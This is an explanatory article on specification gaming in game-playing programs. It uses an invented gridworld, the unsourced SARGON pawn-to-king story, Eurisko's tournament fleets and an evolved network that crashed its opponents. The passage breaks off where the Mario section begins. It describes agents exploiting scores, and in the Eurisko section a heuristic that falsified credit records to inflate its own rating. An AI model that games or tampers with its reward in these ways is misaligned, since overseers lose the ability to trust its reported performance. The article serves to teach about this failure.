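# Specification failure in game-playing agents: the story of the pawn promoted to a king and the record of unintended behaviour

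## How a game-playing program is told what to do

Specification gaming is behaviour by an artificial agent that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind that papers from 2026 still cite for the term. The specification here is everything the designer writes down: the rules, the score, any instructions, and the code that carries them out. The intended outcome is what the designer wanted, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

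Many well-known cases of specification failure come from games. Games are convenient for training and testing agents because they take little computing power to simulate and often run faster than real time, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine-learning research. One agent in a boat-racing game circled for points and never finished the race. In a much-repeated story, an early chess program promotes a pawn to a king. Both examples involve a few parts that nearly every game-playing program has.

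### Listing the possible moves

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, worked out on paper how a general-purpose computer could play the game. According to *Computer Chess and Search*, an overview of the field, most early chess programs built on that paper, although the first report of a full working program did not appear until 1958.

Shannon's program stores the board as 64 numbers, one per square: 0 for an empty square, 1 for a white pawn and so on up to 6 for a white king, with minus signs for Black. A move is a triple (a, b, c), where a is the square the piece leaves and b is the square it moves to. The third number, c, matters only when a pawn reaches the far end of the board, and specifies the piece the pawn becomes. For each type of piece, a subprogram lists the available moves. A controlling program gathers the lists, tries each move, and discards those that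 leave the player's own king in check. Programmers now call this part the move generator.

The program's only information about what chess allows comes from the subprograms that list each piece's moves. When a pawn promotes, Shannon's routine for making moves writes the new piece's number on the destination square without checking which piece it is. The rules of chess permit a queen, rook, bishop or knight, but the program is limited to those four only if the pawn subprogram lists no others. Shannon spelled out the bishop's subprogram as a typical example and left the pawn's to the programmer.

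### Choosing among them

A program can play legal chess with only a move generator, by picking its moves at random. Shannon played a few games against this strategy and generally won by checkmate in four or five moves.

Perfect play is also easy to describe: follow every line to the end of the game and work backwards. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 40 moves a side, which by Shannon's count gives 10^120 lines. A machine that checked one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore looks a few moves ahead, stops, and estimates. The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position P into a number. Shannon's example works out a total V for each side and subtracts Black's total from White's, so that f(P) = V(White) − V(Black). The total for one side is:

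V = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − 0.5(D + S + I) + 0.1M + …

K, Q, R, B, N and P count the side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count its weak pawns (doubled, backward and isolated, respectively), M is the number of legal moves it has, and the dots stand for other terms that Shannon thought a fuller formula should include. Ordinary chess scoring gives the king no value, because losing it ends the game. Shannon accounted for checkmate artificially, by giving the king a value larger than everything else combined. The formula is written for positions in which each side has one king, but no term in it enforces that.

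Look-ahead search then combines the list of moves with the formula. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so nine positions can arise. The program scores all nine and assumes that Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. White's three moves are then worth +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the move worth +1. Choosing the move with the highest minimum score is called minimax, and it works for any number of moves ahead.

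Shannon called some of these coefficients rough estimates and suggested that a higher-level program might adjust them based on the results of games. *Learning to Play Chess* describes KnightCap, a program that did this. It began with every coefficient at zero except the values of the pieces, and played on internet chess servers. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150 in three days and 308 games.

### Learning from reward

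KnightCap learned how much weight to give each feature of a position, but it still used a formula and a search. In reinforcement learning the designer can leave out both. The designer supplies an environment, which is the game or a simulation of it, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives as it acts. In chess the reward can be as simple as +1 for a win. The agent starts by acting more or less at random, and over many attempts training makes it more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation.

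The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy optimises "the reward actually implemented, not the intent imagined by the designer". Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate the gap with a robot that has to move a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place within a certain time and with nothing broken, which they call the ideal specification. The design specification is what goes into the system, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the robot then does, which may be the first sign that the formula was wrong.

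If reward comes only at the end of a long game, an agent that acts at random may never receive any. Designers often add extra reward for intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping.

### Four gaps in a small game

An invented game can show where things go wrong. A porter moves on a five-by-five board, with squares numbered 1 to 25 from left to right, starting in the top row. The porter and a parcel start on square 1, and a house stands on square 5. A river runs down the middle column, with a bridge at the bottom, on square 23. Each turn, the porter takes one step, picks up the parcel or puts it down. The game ends on delivery or after 40 turns, and a delivery scores 30 points minus one for each turn used.

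The designer wants the porter to carry the parcel over the bridge and keep it dry. That takes 14 turns (1 to pick it up, 12 to walk and 1 to put it down) and scores 16.

Suppose first that the designer draws a river on the screen but leaves out the rule that the porter may not walk into it. The move generator then lists the step from 2 to 3 like any other. Going straight along the top row takes 6 turns and scores 24. The parcel gets wet, but there is no penalty for that. A search program will select this route, and a trained agent that finds it by chance will come to prefer it. Human players bring common sense about rivers to the game, whereas an agent, as Dharna and colleagues put it, "is bound only by what is actually implemented".

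A score that stands in for the goal can also cause trouble. Suppose the designer forbids the river, then finds that the porter almost never reaches the house by chance and so learns nothing. Picking up the parcel is a sensible first step, so the designer adds 2 points for every pick-up. Delivery over the bridge now earns 18 points, but picking the parcel up and putting it down again for all 40 turns earns 40. The bonus is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing wanted. Krakovna and colleagues trace the circling boat to the same cause.

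Shaping can avoid this. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), which deliberately builds a gap between proxy and goal into a small cleaning game to measure it exactly, restates a result that Ng and colleagues published in 1999. Extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ assigns a value to every state, s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and γ is the discount on future reward. Under this rule, with no discounting, the porter would lose 2 points at every put-down, so the cycle would earn nothing.

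A bug in the simulator opens another gap. In a version without the bonus, the porter is meant to stop at the edge of the board, but the programmer forgot to test for the left edge. The code handles a step to the left by subtracting 1 from the number of the square, so a step left from square 6 leads to square 5, which is the house. The porter can pick up, move down, move left and put down, scoring 26 points in 4 turns. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the deeper problem in such cases is a false assumption, often one that never occurred to the designer, and that it can arise even without a simulator. For example, a program that routes real traffic might rest on the assumption that the road network's software has no security holes.

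The last gap is an evaluator that can be fooled. The designer gives up on formulas and asks a person to watch the house through a camera and approve or reject each delivery. (Designers often train a network, called a reward model, on such judgements and use its output as the reward.) On camera, the porter hides whatever is on its square, so a porter that walks over the bridge empty-handed and stops on the doorstep looks exactly like one that has just put the parcel down. Dharna and colleagues retell a real case in which a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and the object it should have grasped. The original researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

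Dharna and colleagues sort their own cases into flawed rewards and insufficiently constrained environments, but call the boundary between them "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and constraints together specify the task. In the river example, the designer could ban the step into the water, or leave it legal and deduct 20 points for a wet parcel. Either change would send the porter back to the bridge.

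### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the agent exploits a reward or score, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines it as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models that take undesired actions and score highly for them.

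Krakovna distinguishes gaming a reward's design from tampering with its implementation. The pick-up bonus is a case of reward gaming, because the game gives exactly the reward the designer intended, but the design was poor. In reward tampering, the agent exploits or alters the mechanism that computes the score, and the design itself may be faultless. Suppose the porter's program keeps the score in the memory cell right after the 25 cells of the board. A porter that steps right from square 25 arrives at cell 26. If it puts the parcel down there, the program writes the parcel's code number, say 99, over the score.

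*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a board-game agent that physically interferes with the sensor that counts the points. Even an abstract score has to be computed by a machine or a person, and an agent with enough reach could tamper with the machine or influence the person. Krakovna and colleagues, for example, imagine a traffic system that earns high reward by nudging its users towards easier destinations to reach, instead of giving them better directions to the places they had in mind.

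Researchers use the word "tampering" differently. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter, Krakovna and colleagues, 2019) reserves it for improper influence on the reward process, either on the reward function or on the information that reaches it. Exploiting a flaw in the scoring code without changing the code counts as tampering in Krakovna's broader usage, but probably not in this one. The porter on the doorstep is even harder to classify. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) discusses tricking a learned reward model under the heading of gaming, but the porter controls what the judge sees, which comes close to interfering with the information.

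### Ordinary bugs, poor play and the unclear cases

An ordinary bug makes a program misbehave regardless of the score. If the missing edge test occasionally threw a randomly moving porter across the board, that would be an ordinary bug. It becomes specification gaming when search or training selects the step because it raises the score. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, since the learning algorithm has worked as it should. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* makes the same point about an agent that exploits a memory error in its own reward function: to the agent, this is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

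A program that plays poorly fails by the standard of its own specification. Shannon warned that the evaluation function misleads in the middle of an exchange. If the program stops looking just after White has captured a queen, the formula scores White as a queen ahead, although Black will recapture on the next move. A program that relies on such scores will play badly. It has also maximised a formula and missed the goal, but the formula was only a means of winning under the written rules of chess, and the resulting game is a loss under those rules. Shannon's remedy was to search on until the position is quiet. More search helps a program of this kind, whereas more training only makes the porter get its 40 points more reliably. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

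*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a suite of small test games that let researchers measure how well an agent does what its designers want. Each game has a reward that the agent receives and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that captures the designers' intent. A game poses a specification problem if the two differ and a robustness problem if they are identical. Goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained on a correct reward pursues a wrong goal in new situations, is therefore a separate failure from specification gaming.

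Outside test games, designers usually have no hidden function to consult. Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to inventive. A robot arm that flipped a Lego brick over instead of stacking it is near the first end, and move 37, which astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it in its second game against Lee Sedol, is near the second. They concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. The designer's purpose also matters, because someone who uses Atari games only to test whether a learning algorithm can raise a score has no reason to mind a loophole. A designer who watches the porter wade through the river may also decide that a wet parcel is acceptable after all.

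## The story of the chess program that promoted a pawn to a king

According to the story, an early chess program moved a pawn to the far end of the board and promoted it to a second king. Its programmers had given the king a higher value than any other piece and had forgotten to include the rule that a pawn cannot become a king. People who tell the story often identify the program as SARGON, which Dan and Kathe Spracklen began writing in California in 1977. The story is a clear example of specification failure because the program follows every rule it was given and raises its score, but does so with a move no chess player would accept.

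The story is unsourced, with no date, opponent, record of the game or known first-hand account. Anyone can still check whether a program built on Shannon's plan would behave this way, and how well the behaviour fits what people have written about SARGON.

### Why a king would beat a queen

A chess column in The Independent says that a pawn can be promoted to any other piece "(except a king, of course)". Human players hardly need that exception spelled out, but a program's rules must include it.

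Suppose White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, and Black has only a king. In Shannon's evaluation function, a king counts 200, a queen 9 and a pawn 1, so the position scores (200 + 1) − 200 = +1 for White. The table gives the score after each possible promotion, leaving out the small terms for mobility and weak pawns.

| The pawn becomes | White's total | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
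| a bishop or knight | 203 | +3 | 2 |
| a rook | 205 | +5 | 4 |
| a queen | 209 | +9 | 8 |
| a king | 400 | +200 | 199 |

The queen scores slightly higher on mobility. On the edge of an empty board, a queen has 21 moves and a king has at most 5. At 0.1 points a move, that difference adds about 1.6 points to the queen's score, far less than the king's 191-point lead.

Any king value above the queen's 9 would produce the same choice. Shannon's king had to outweigh all of a side's other pieces, which add up to 39 points at the start of the game and to 103 if all eight pawns become queens. A value that large also makes the king the best promotion, if the move generator allows it.

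Real programs have used king values of this kind. The source file *gnuchess.c*, from the free program GNU Chess, gives a pawn 100 points, a queen 1,100 and a king 1,200. By those values alone, promoting a pawn to a queen would gain 1,000 points, and promoting it to a king would gain 1,100. The margin is much smaller than Shannon's, but a program that picks the highest score would still choose the king.

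### A missing rule and a harmless number

A chess program will promote a pawn to a king only if its move generator includes the king among the possible promotions and its evaluation function adds to the score for each extra king.

| | Each king counts 200 | Kings left out of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Generator offers only the four legal pieces | queen, +8 | queen, +8 |
| Generator also offers a king | king, +199 | queen, +8 |

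In the top row, every position the search can reach has one king on each side. The two 200s cancel, so the king's value never affects the choice between promotions. A programmer could test the formula over thousands of legal games and find nothing wrong. The missing rule is also harmless in the right-hand column, where turning a pawn into a king would lose a point.

The formula worked until the rule against promoting a pawn to a king went missing, so the missing rule can fairly be called the cause of the fault. A programmer could still repair it in either of two places, by restoring the rule or by no longer counting kings. The second repair is common practice for other reasons. A Stanford University page on Shannon's function suggests an extremely high score, perhaps infinity, for a position in which the opponent's king is in checkmate. Spracklen and Spracklen, in *Computer Chess*, describe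 the same approach in SARGON, where checkmating the opponent is "infinitely good" and being checkmated infinitely bad. A program that scores checkmate directly doesn't need to give the king a value as well, although its programmers may still do so for some other calculation.

GNU's *Two Kings* describes a chess variant that includes both precautions, even though each side starts with two kings. Its table of pieces has a dash in place of the king's point value, and it lists only the queen, rook, bishop and knight as promotions.

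### What a second king does to checkmate

A chess program's tests for check and checkmate assume that each side has one king. If a side has two, the outcome depends on details the programmer probably never thought about.

One common way to write the test for check is to store the king's square in a variable and update it when the king moves. That variable would never hold the square of a promoted king. The opponent could attack the new king without giving check and capture it like any other piece, while checkmate of the old king would still end the game. The promotion would raise White's score by 199 points, although the new piece could move only one square at a time. Because the formula would still count that piece as 200 points, the program would give up its queen and both rooks to save it.

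Another program might scan the board from a1 to h8 and stop at the first king of the right colour. White promotes on the eighth rank, near the end of the scan, so the program would normally find the old king first and keep testing it. Black promotes on the first rank, so the program would usually find the new king first and stop testing the old one.

A stricter test would examine every king and forbid any move that left one of them attacked, which would make the extra king a weakness. If a knight attacked both kings at once, moving one would leave the other in check, so a lone knight could deliver checkmate unless it could be captured.

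Shannon's formula treats checkmate as the loss of 200 points. A side that has two kings and loses one still has as many as its opponent, so the formula would score the position as roughly level and count only the loss of the second king as defeat.

Children have run into the same puzzle. In *I Promoted My King to a Queen*, a discussion on the US Chess forum, a tournament official recalls a game between two players aged six or seven. Black had promoted a pawn to a king "just for insurance", so after White captured one black king, another was still on the board, and White wanted to know what to do next. The players had agreed on a move that the rules forbid, and then had no rule for how the game should end.

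Under these scores, promoting a pawn to a king would gain 199 points, about five times the value of a side's entire starting army apart from the king. Once its look-ahead reached such a promotion, a faulty program would sacrifice nearly anything to get the pawn through. It would do this in game after game, and its opponents would remember it.

### SARGON's record

According to van Son, in *Sargon fought until the very end!*, the Spracklens did most of the intensive work on SARGON in January 1978, on a home computer on their kitchen table. In March they entered it in a microcomputer tournament in San Jose with eleven participants, and it won all five of its games. Kathe Spracklen played up to 200 tournament games a year, so the couple knew the promotion rule well. That doesn't rule out the mistake, because the story is about a rule too obvious to write down. But neither van Son, who follows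 the couple's programs from 1977 to 1993, nor the Spracklens themselves, in *Computer Chess*, mention a pawn that became a king.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sargon* gives the moves of a game that includes one early promotion. In December 1978 an improved version, Sargon II, played the program Awit, which ran on a multi-million-dollar mainframe, before a large audience in Washington. On move 64 Sargon II promoted a pawn to a queen on b8, and two moves later it gave checkmate. The game doesn't prove that the first version could not have made a king, because Sargon II was a revised program and the queen was the right choice on any sensible scoring. It does show Sargon II promoting a pawn correctly within a year of the first version's debut.

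The first version of Sargon survives in print. The Computer History Museum holds a 75-page listing, *SARGON* (Spracklen and Spracklen, 1978), and the Hayden Book Company published the code as a book. In *Sargon 1978*, Forster (2020) announced that he had converted the book's code to run on modern computers. Such a port is useful evidence because it keeps the original program's rules and evaluation while letting people play far more games than anyone managed in 1978.

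SARGON's program listing can show whether the story is true of that program. The search must choose the new piece, the king must be among the choices, and kings must count as material. If the promotion routine always writes a queen, the king's value makes no difference. The program's number codes would make such a routine easy to write. *How to set Level for Sargon using Tarrasch* (phillipeaton, 2020), a discussion about moving SARGON to a 1982 games console, includes code that reads the piece from three binary digits. A pawn is 001, a queen 101 and a king 110, so turning a pawn into a queen changes one digit, while turning it into a king changes all three. This only suggests what a programmer would find convenient, and the promotion routine itself still has to be checked.

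Some people do remember SARGON making illegal moves. In *Sargon chess game with option to save/load match* (Szilagyi, 2023), a newsgroup thread about another revival of the program, Roger Hanscom recalled the version from the book "cheating" in the early 1980s. He wrote that when few pieces were left, it made illegal moves, and sometimes pieces disappeared. Szilagyi passed the complaint to Forster, who answered that SARGON plays "absolutely legal chess. Not particularly well, but very legally". Forster added that other people had run his port against many engines, and he had heard of no illegal moves. Another participant remembered that a computer magazine had printed a fix for a bug in the published source, and that the Spracklens had acknowledged the fix, but could no longer find the article.

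A similar report comes from the forum where Forster announced his port. In a thread where Hoibakk (2020) and other enthusiasts shared memories of the program, a user described converting the book's code for a Sinclair Spectrum. The converted program played decent chess but made occasional illegal moves, which the user suspected were caused by the conversion. Forster said he had found nothing he needed to change, but he did identify an apparent bug in which the program fails to set a pointer before using it and may write a score into a fixed location in memory. He also made several mistakes when he replaced the book's numerical jump instructions, and had to find them one at a time. Anyone who typed in the listing by hand could have made similar mistakes.

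None of these players mentions a king. They describe ordinary bugs, from memories up to 40 years old. Their reports might explain how SARGON got a reputation for breaking the rules. A joke by the manufacturers may also have contributed, since van Son describes a later SARGON machine that displayed "May I Cheat" when it was losing. This is a guess, but either could have helped attach the program's name to a story that began elsewhere.

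SARGON did lack some rules of chess. phillipeaton found that the first version did not recognise stalemate, a draw in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. The Spracklens added it in Sargon II. A program that scores a stalemate by counting material may calculate that it is a queen ahead when the game is already drawn. Szilagyi notes that SARGON also ignores the rule that allows a draw when a position occurs three times, and suggests that the Spracklens left it out because it was hard to program. Shannon had omitted the same rule in 1950 for simplicity. It is therefore realistic that an early chess program would lack a rule, but the known omissions concern draws, and none of them gives a player an extra piece.

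The SARGON version of the story is unlikely. The program had many users, the behaviour would have been hard to miss, and people who complained about its illegal moves described something else.

### Loopholes in the laws of chess

Human rule-makers may also have left gaps. Participants in *chess oddities* (2019), a discussion on a personal blog, describe three promotion options from the nineteenth century that no longer exist: a second king, a pawn that stays a pawn, and a piece of the opponent's colour. One participant asks whether an opponent would have to checkmate both kings, and is told that one was enough. A blog is weak evidence for the wording of an old rulebook, and the reading of such rules is open to dispute. Still, these are the options one would expect from a rule that said only "any piece". Even promotion to an enemy piece could help a player if the extra piece blocked the enemy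 king's escape.

A similar story is told about castling. In 1972 the Dutch writer Tim Krabbé published a chess problem in which a pawn promotes to a rook on e8 and the white king, still on e1, castles with it up the file. Neither the king nor the new rook has moved, so this "vertical castling" is legal if the rule requires only an unmoved king, an unmoved rook and a clear path between them. Chess writers disagree about whether the official laws of the time allowed it.

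Another story about a pawn promoted to a king is openly fictional. *A game in the train with Euwe*, on the Chess Variant Pages, retells it from the autumn 2001 issue of a Dutch youth chess magazine. Max Euwe, a former world champion, plays a stranger on a train and expects him to promote a pawn to a queen, after which Euwe will give checkmate with a bishop. The stranger makes a king instead, and Euwe would rather not argue. The surprise is the same as in the SARGON story, but here a man breaks a published rule of chess, and nothing connects the tale to any computer program.

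In a human game, an opponent or arbiter can object to an odd reading of the rules. The tournament official on the US Chess forum, for example, walked over and asked what had happened. A chess program's search applies whatever moves the move generator lists, thousands of times a minute, with nobody there to object.

### The tank story and the use of unsourced examples

In a better-known legend of this type from artificial intelligence, researchers train a neural network to recognise tanks in photographs, and it does very well. Then someone notices that the photographs with tanks were taken in different weather, or at a different time of day, from those without, and that the network has learned to recognise the difference in light instead of the tanks.

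In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen collected versions of the story going back to 1992, along with two related anecdotes from the 1960s, and found that they contradict one another on basic details. The story most likely began with a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, about whether a network of this sort might have picked up on something other than the tanks. Over the years, people seem to have started retelling this speculation as fact. Branwen concludes that the event probably never happened.

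The chess story could have grown the same way, from a lecturer saying "suppose nobody told it that a pawn can't become a king". Its origin remains unknown because it has no record like the dozens of dated versions that Branwen compared.

Branwen thinks it matters whether a story is true, even if its lesson is sound. Biased training data is a real problem, but the tank story exaggerates it and misleads people about the risks, and real examples would serve better. The same objection applies to the SARGON story. People who hear it will reasonably take it as evidence of how often such things happen and how they come to light, but an invented case is no evidence of either. A sceptic who finds out that the story has no source may also start to doubt the well-documented case of the boat that circled for points.

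The case for keeping the story is that it teaches a mechanism in under a minute to anyone who knows how a pawn moves. It is stronger in this respect than the tank story, where only an experiment can show whether a network trained on certain photographs would learn the weather or the tanks. The chess program's choice can be worked out from Shannon's values. If the move generator offers a king, the program will choose it, because promoting to a king gains 199 points and promoting to a queen gains only 8.

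That defence justifies using the story as a hypothetical example, but not as an account of something that happened. A teacher can say "suppose a chess program counts 200 points for a king and nobody has written down the ban on promoting a pawn to one", and the reasoning still holds without the claim that Dan and Kathe Spracklen made the mistake, which nobody has shown.

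## Documented cases before deep learning

Some early accounts of specification failure in games come from a named author or witness, unlike the story of the pawn and the king. Three of them concern a space war game in 1981, a student competition in 1997 and a set of Nintendo games in 2013. None of the programs used deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which most later game-playing agents rely on.

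### How Eurisko rated its own rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived the program Eurisko in 1976. He wanted it to make discoveries in a field and to find new heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how he applied it to mathematics, chip design, games and several other subjects.

Eurisko stores each concept as a record with named slots. The record for the energy gun, a weapon in one of the games, has slots for the kind of thing it is, its chance of hitting and its Worth, a number from 0 to 1000. The gun's Worth started at 500. A ship could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns, so ships that relied on them kept losing over many simulated battles, and the Worth fell to 100.

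Eurisko's heuristics are records too, so one heuristic can modify another. In one run, a heuristic was to generalise any operation that had often succeeded. Eurisko applied it to a rule called H12, changing an "and" in the rule's conditions to an "or". The new version's conditions marked it as relevant much more often, but it was no more useful. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever making that change in a heuristic's conditions.

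Each heuristic has a Worth, and other things being equal, Eurisko runs the heuristic with the higher Worth. Worth works much like a reward, because it stands in for usefulness and a heuristic that gains more of it gets more chances to run.

### A fleet of armoured rocks

In Trillion Credit Squadron, a version of the science-fiction game Traveller, each player designs a war fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Players weigh armour against speed, fuel and weapons under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat counted about 50 parameters per ship, with around 10 values for each, and up to 100 different ships in a fleet, which is far too many combinations to search systematically.

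Lenat added 146 concepts to Eurisko by hand, covering weapons, types of damage and the rules of battle. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and compared the winner with the loser. It then proposed general rules that would have favoured the winning design and tested them against records of earlier battles. If several rules survived, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and had them fight each other. Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles in total, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a magazine-style profile based on an interview with Lenat.

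The early changes were random, but they soon showed that fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and more armour. One resulting heuristic was that the right choice is nearly always close to an extreme, but not quite at it. The final fleet had 96 ships, just under the limit of 100, and 75 of them were slow, heavily armoured missile ships. According to Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a war-gamer's blog that reproduces the designs, their hulls were hollowed-out asteroids, which were cheap under the rules.

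Lenat entered the fleet in a six-round knockout tournament in San Mateo, California, over the Fourth of July weekend in 1981. He had never played the game or seen anyone play it. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships with big guns and thin armour. The game's designers had also concluded, using their own mathematical optimisation model, that the best fleet was about 20 giant ships. In a typical battle, Eurisko's fleet lost 15 ships and the enemy 5 in the first exchange of fire, leaving 81 against 15. The count then went to 70 against 11, and after two more exchanges to 46 against 1. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned before firing a shot.

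Several of Eurisko's designs depended on quirks in the rules:

- A hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 on board, which was still enough.
- Most ships carried a single laser that was useless in combat. It was there to absorb damage, because of the unrealistic way the rules assigned hits to a ship's equipment.
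- In one simulation a tiny, agile lifeboat was the last survivor of a losing fleet, and the enemy could not hit it. Eurisko made such a ship a standard part of the fleet, then designed another whose only use was to destroy enemy ships of the same kind.

Lenat won the final without fighting because of the lifeboat. He pointed out to his opponent that if the battle went badly, he could leave only this small ship in the front line, withdraw the rest for repairs and start again, as often as necessary. The opponent checked the figures and surrendered.

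The organisers then changed the rules. They banned the repair of damaged ships, for example, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. For 1982 Eurisko produced almost the opposite fleet, mostly very fast ships with no armour, and Lenat won again. He did not enter in 1983. He told Johnson that the organisers had "basically asked us not to compete again" and had said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won that year.

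### What supports the account, and whose win it was

Lenat is the main source for this account, and he had an interest in the program's reputation, but other evidence supports the outline. In 1995, players on a Traveller mailing list reported that the game's magazine had printed the 1981 fleet as Lenat's, without mentioning a computer (posts collected in *HG Starships* by Munn, Clark and colleagues). *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft set of rule changes, notes that "Rocks" had won tournaments instead of the expected wedge-shaped warships, that the nuclear missile was the best weapon, and that some games had run past 400 turns without a result.

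Some details of the Eurisko story are less well supported. Lenat called Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States, but Hobby Pages lists three such championships in 1981, with different winners and no play-off. The crew trick may belong to another design, because the published ship list shows no crew of 101, although it leaves one class's crew blank. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final 1982 rules only a week or so beforehand. But Housman's draft dates from February 1982 and is among Lenat's computer files, so Lenat probably knew months earlier what kind of changes to expect.

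The story has also grown with retelling. In Gladwell's *How David Beats Goliath* (2009), the winning fleet consists of a thousand defenceless, immobile ships, and Lenat recalls that the second fleet sank its own damaged ships to keep its average agility up. His 1983 paper describes a fleet of 96 ships, most of them heavily armoured, and does not mention the sinking.

Eurisko also had a great deal of help from Lenat, who read through its results every morning, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko about 40%. He said the program came up with all the unusual designs and recognised the value of most of them, while he recognised the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of time. The fleet is therefore poor evidence of what an unsupervised program would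 have done in 1981, but better evidence that a search not guided by naval convention can find loopholes that experienced players overlook.

Whether the fleet was a case of specification gaming depends on whose intentions count. Lenat wrote that his goal was "to win the tournament, not break new ground in real warfare", and the program did win. The organisers had written rules meant to produce plausible space battles and got slow, heavily armoured ships instead, so for them the rules had failed. Yet the fleet broke none of those rules, and the runner-up in 1981 had brought a similar though less extreme one, which nobody would call a malfunction. The fleets are best described as clever legal play that exposed a badly written game.

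### The heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

Another episode in the same paper is a clear case of gaming. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what made it so valuable. When they monitored it, they found that whenever another part of the program made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson gives much the same account and adds that the heuristic did nothing useful.

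Lenat intended Worth to identify heuristics that lead to good discoveries. The program assigned credit using a written record that any heuristic could edit. H59 falsified this record without making any discoveries. This is reward tampering even in the narrow sense that Everitt and colleagues use, because the heuristic corrupted the information from which the program calculated its reward.

Lenat found this kind of cheating "particularly difficult" to prevent. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could have changed any safeguard he wrote there. He finally moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program could not modify.

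Another heuristic directed Eurisko to delete all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. It was machine-made too, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first, which ended the problem. This was an ordinary bug because the heuristic gained nothing from the deletions, whereas H59 owed its high standing entirely to the false credit.

The only evidence for H59 is Lenat's testimony. He had little reason to invent an embarrassing fault, and he described both the mechanism and the repair. But he said he had kept no copy of the program, and for decades nobody else could examine it. After Lenat died in 2023, White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that he had found the files in a public archive of Stanford's old computer system, where a password had protected them during Lenat's lifetime. Another enthusiast soon got Eurisko running with almost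 no changes. New runs could show whether self-crediting rules appear again, although nobody can repeat the choices Lenat made each morning.

### A move too far away to store

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a competition in which students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes what happened.

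Most students submitted programs that searched ahead. One entry instead used a neural network produced by simulated evolution, in which the computer tries many networks, keeps the best and makes altered copies of them. The network took the board as input and returned the coordinates of its next move. Because the board had no edge, the coordinates needed a very wide range, so the output units used an exponential function. A small change inside the network could therefore move the chosen square very far. For example, e^5 is about 148, while e^14 is about 1.2 million.

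Evolution came to favour networks that opened by playing on an extremely distant square. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Storing every square of a grid a million squares wide and a million high would take a trillion entries, whereas a program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed just one more entry and could have played on.

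The distant move was legal but a terrible start to a game of five-in-a-row. It won because the class's scoring counted a crash as a loss. The organisers wanted to find the program that played best, but their rules also rewarded a player for crashing its opponent's program. The bug was in the other students' code, which had worked as long as players put their pieces near one another. In Eurisko's tournament, by contrast, the losing players could see the fleet and understand why they were losing.

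Lehman and colleagues classify the case as evolution exposing a bug, but do not record whether Miikkulainen let the wins stand or changed the rules. They also do not explain how the network was tested against other students' programs before the competition, although evolution could favour the distant move only if some test opponents crashed. Miikkulainen co-wrote the paper, so the account is far better than hearsay. However, it is a paragraph published 21 years after the event, with no program, match record or student's name.

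### Learning what winning means from a recording

The programs in the first two cases played under rules and scores that people had written. Murphy's program, described in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013), instead worked out its own measure of success. The paper appeared on 1 April at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke research, with a note stating "This work is 100% real". Murphy published the code and videos alongside this detailed first-hand report.

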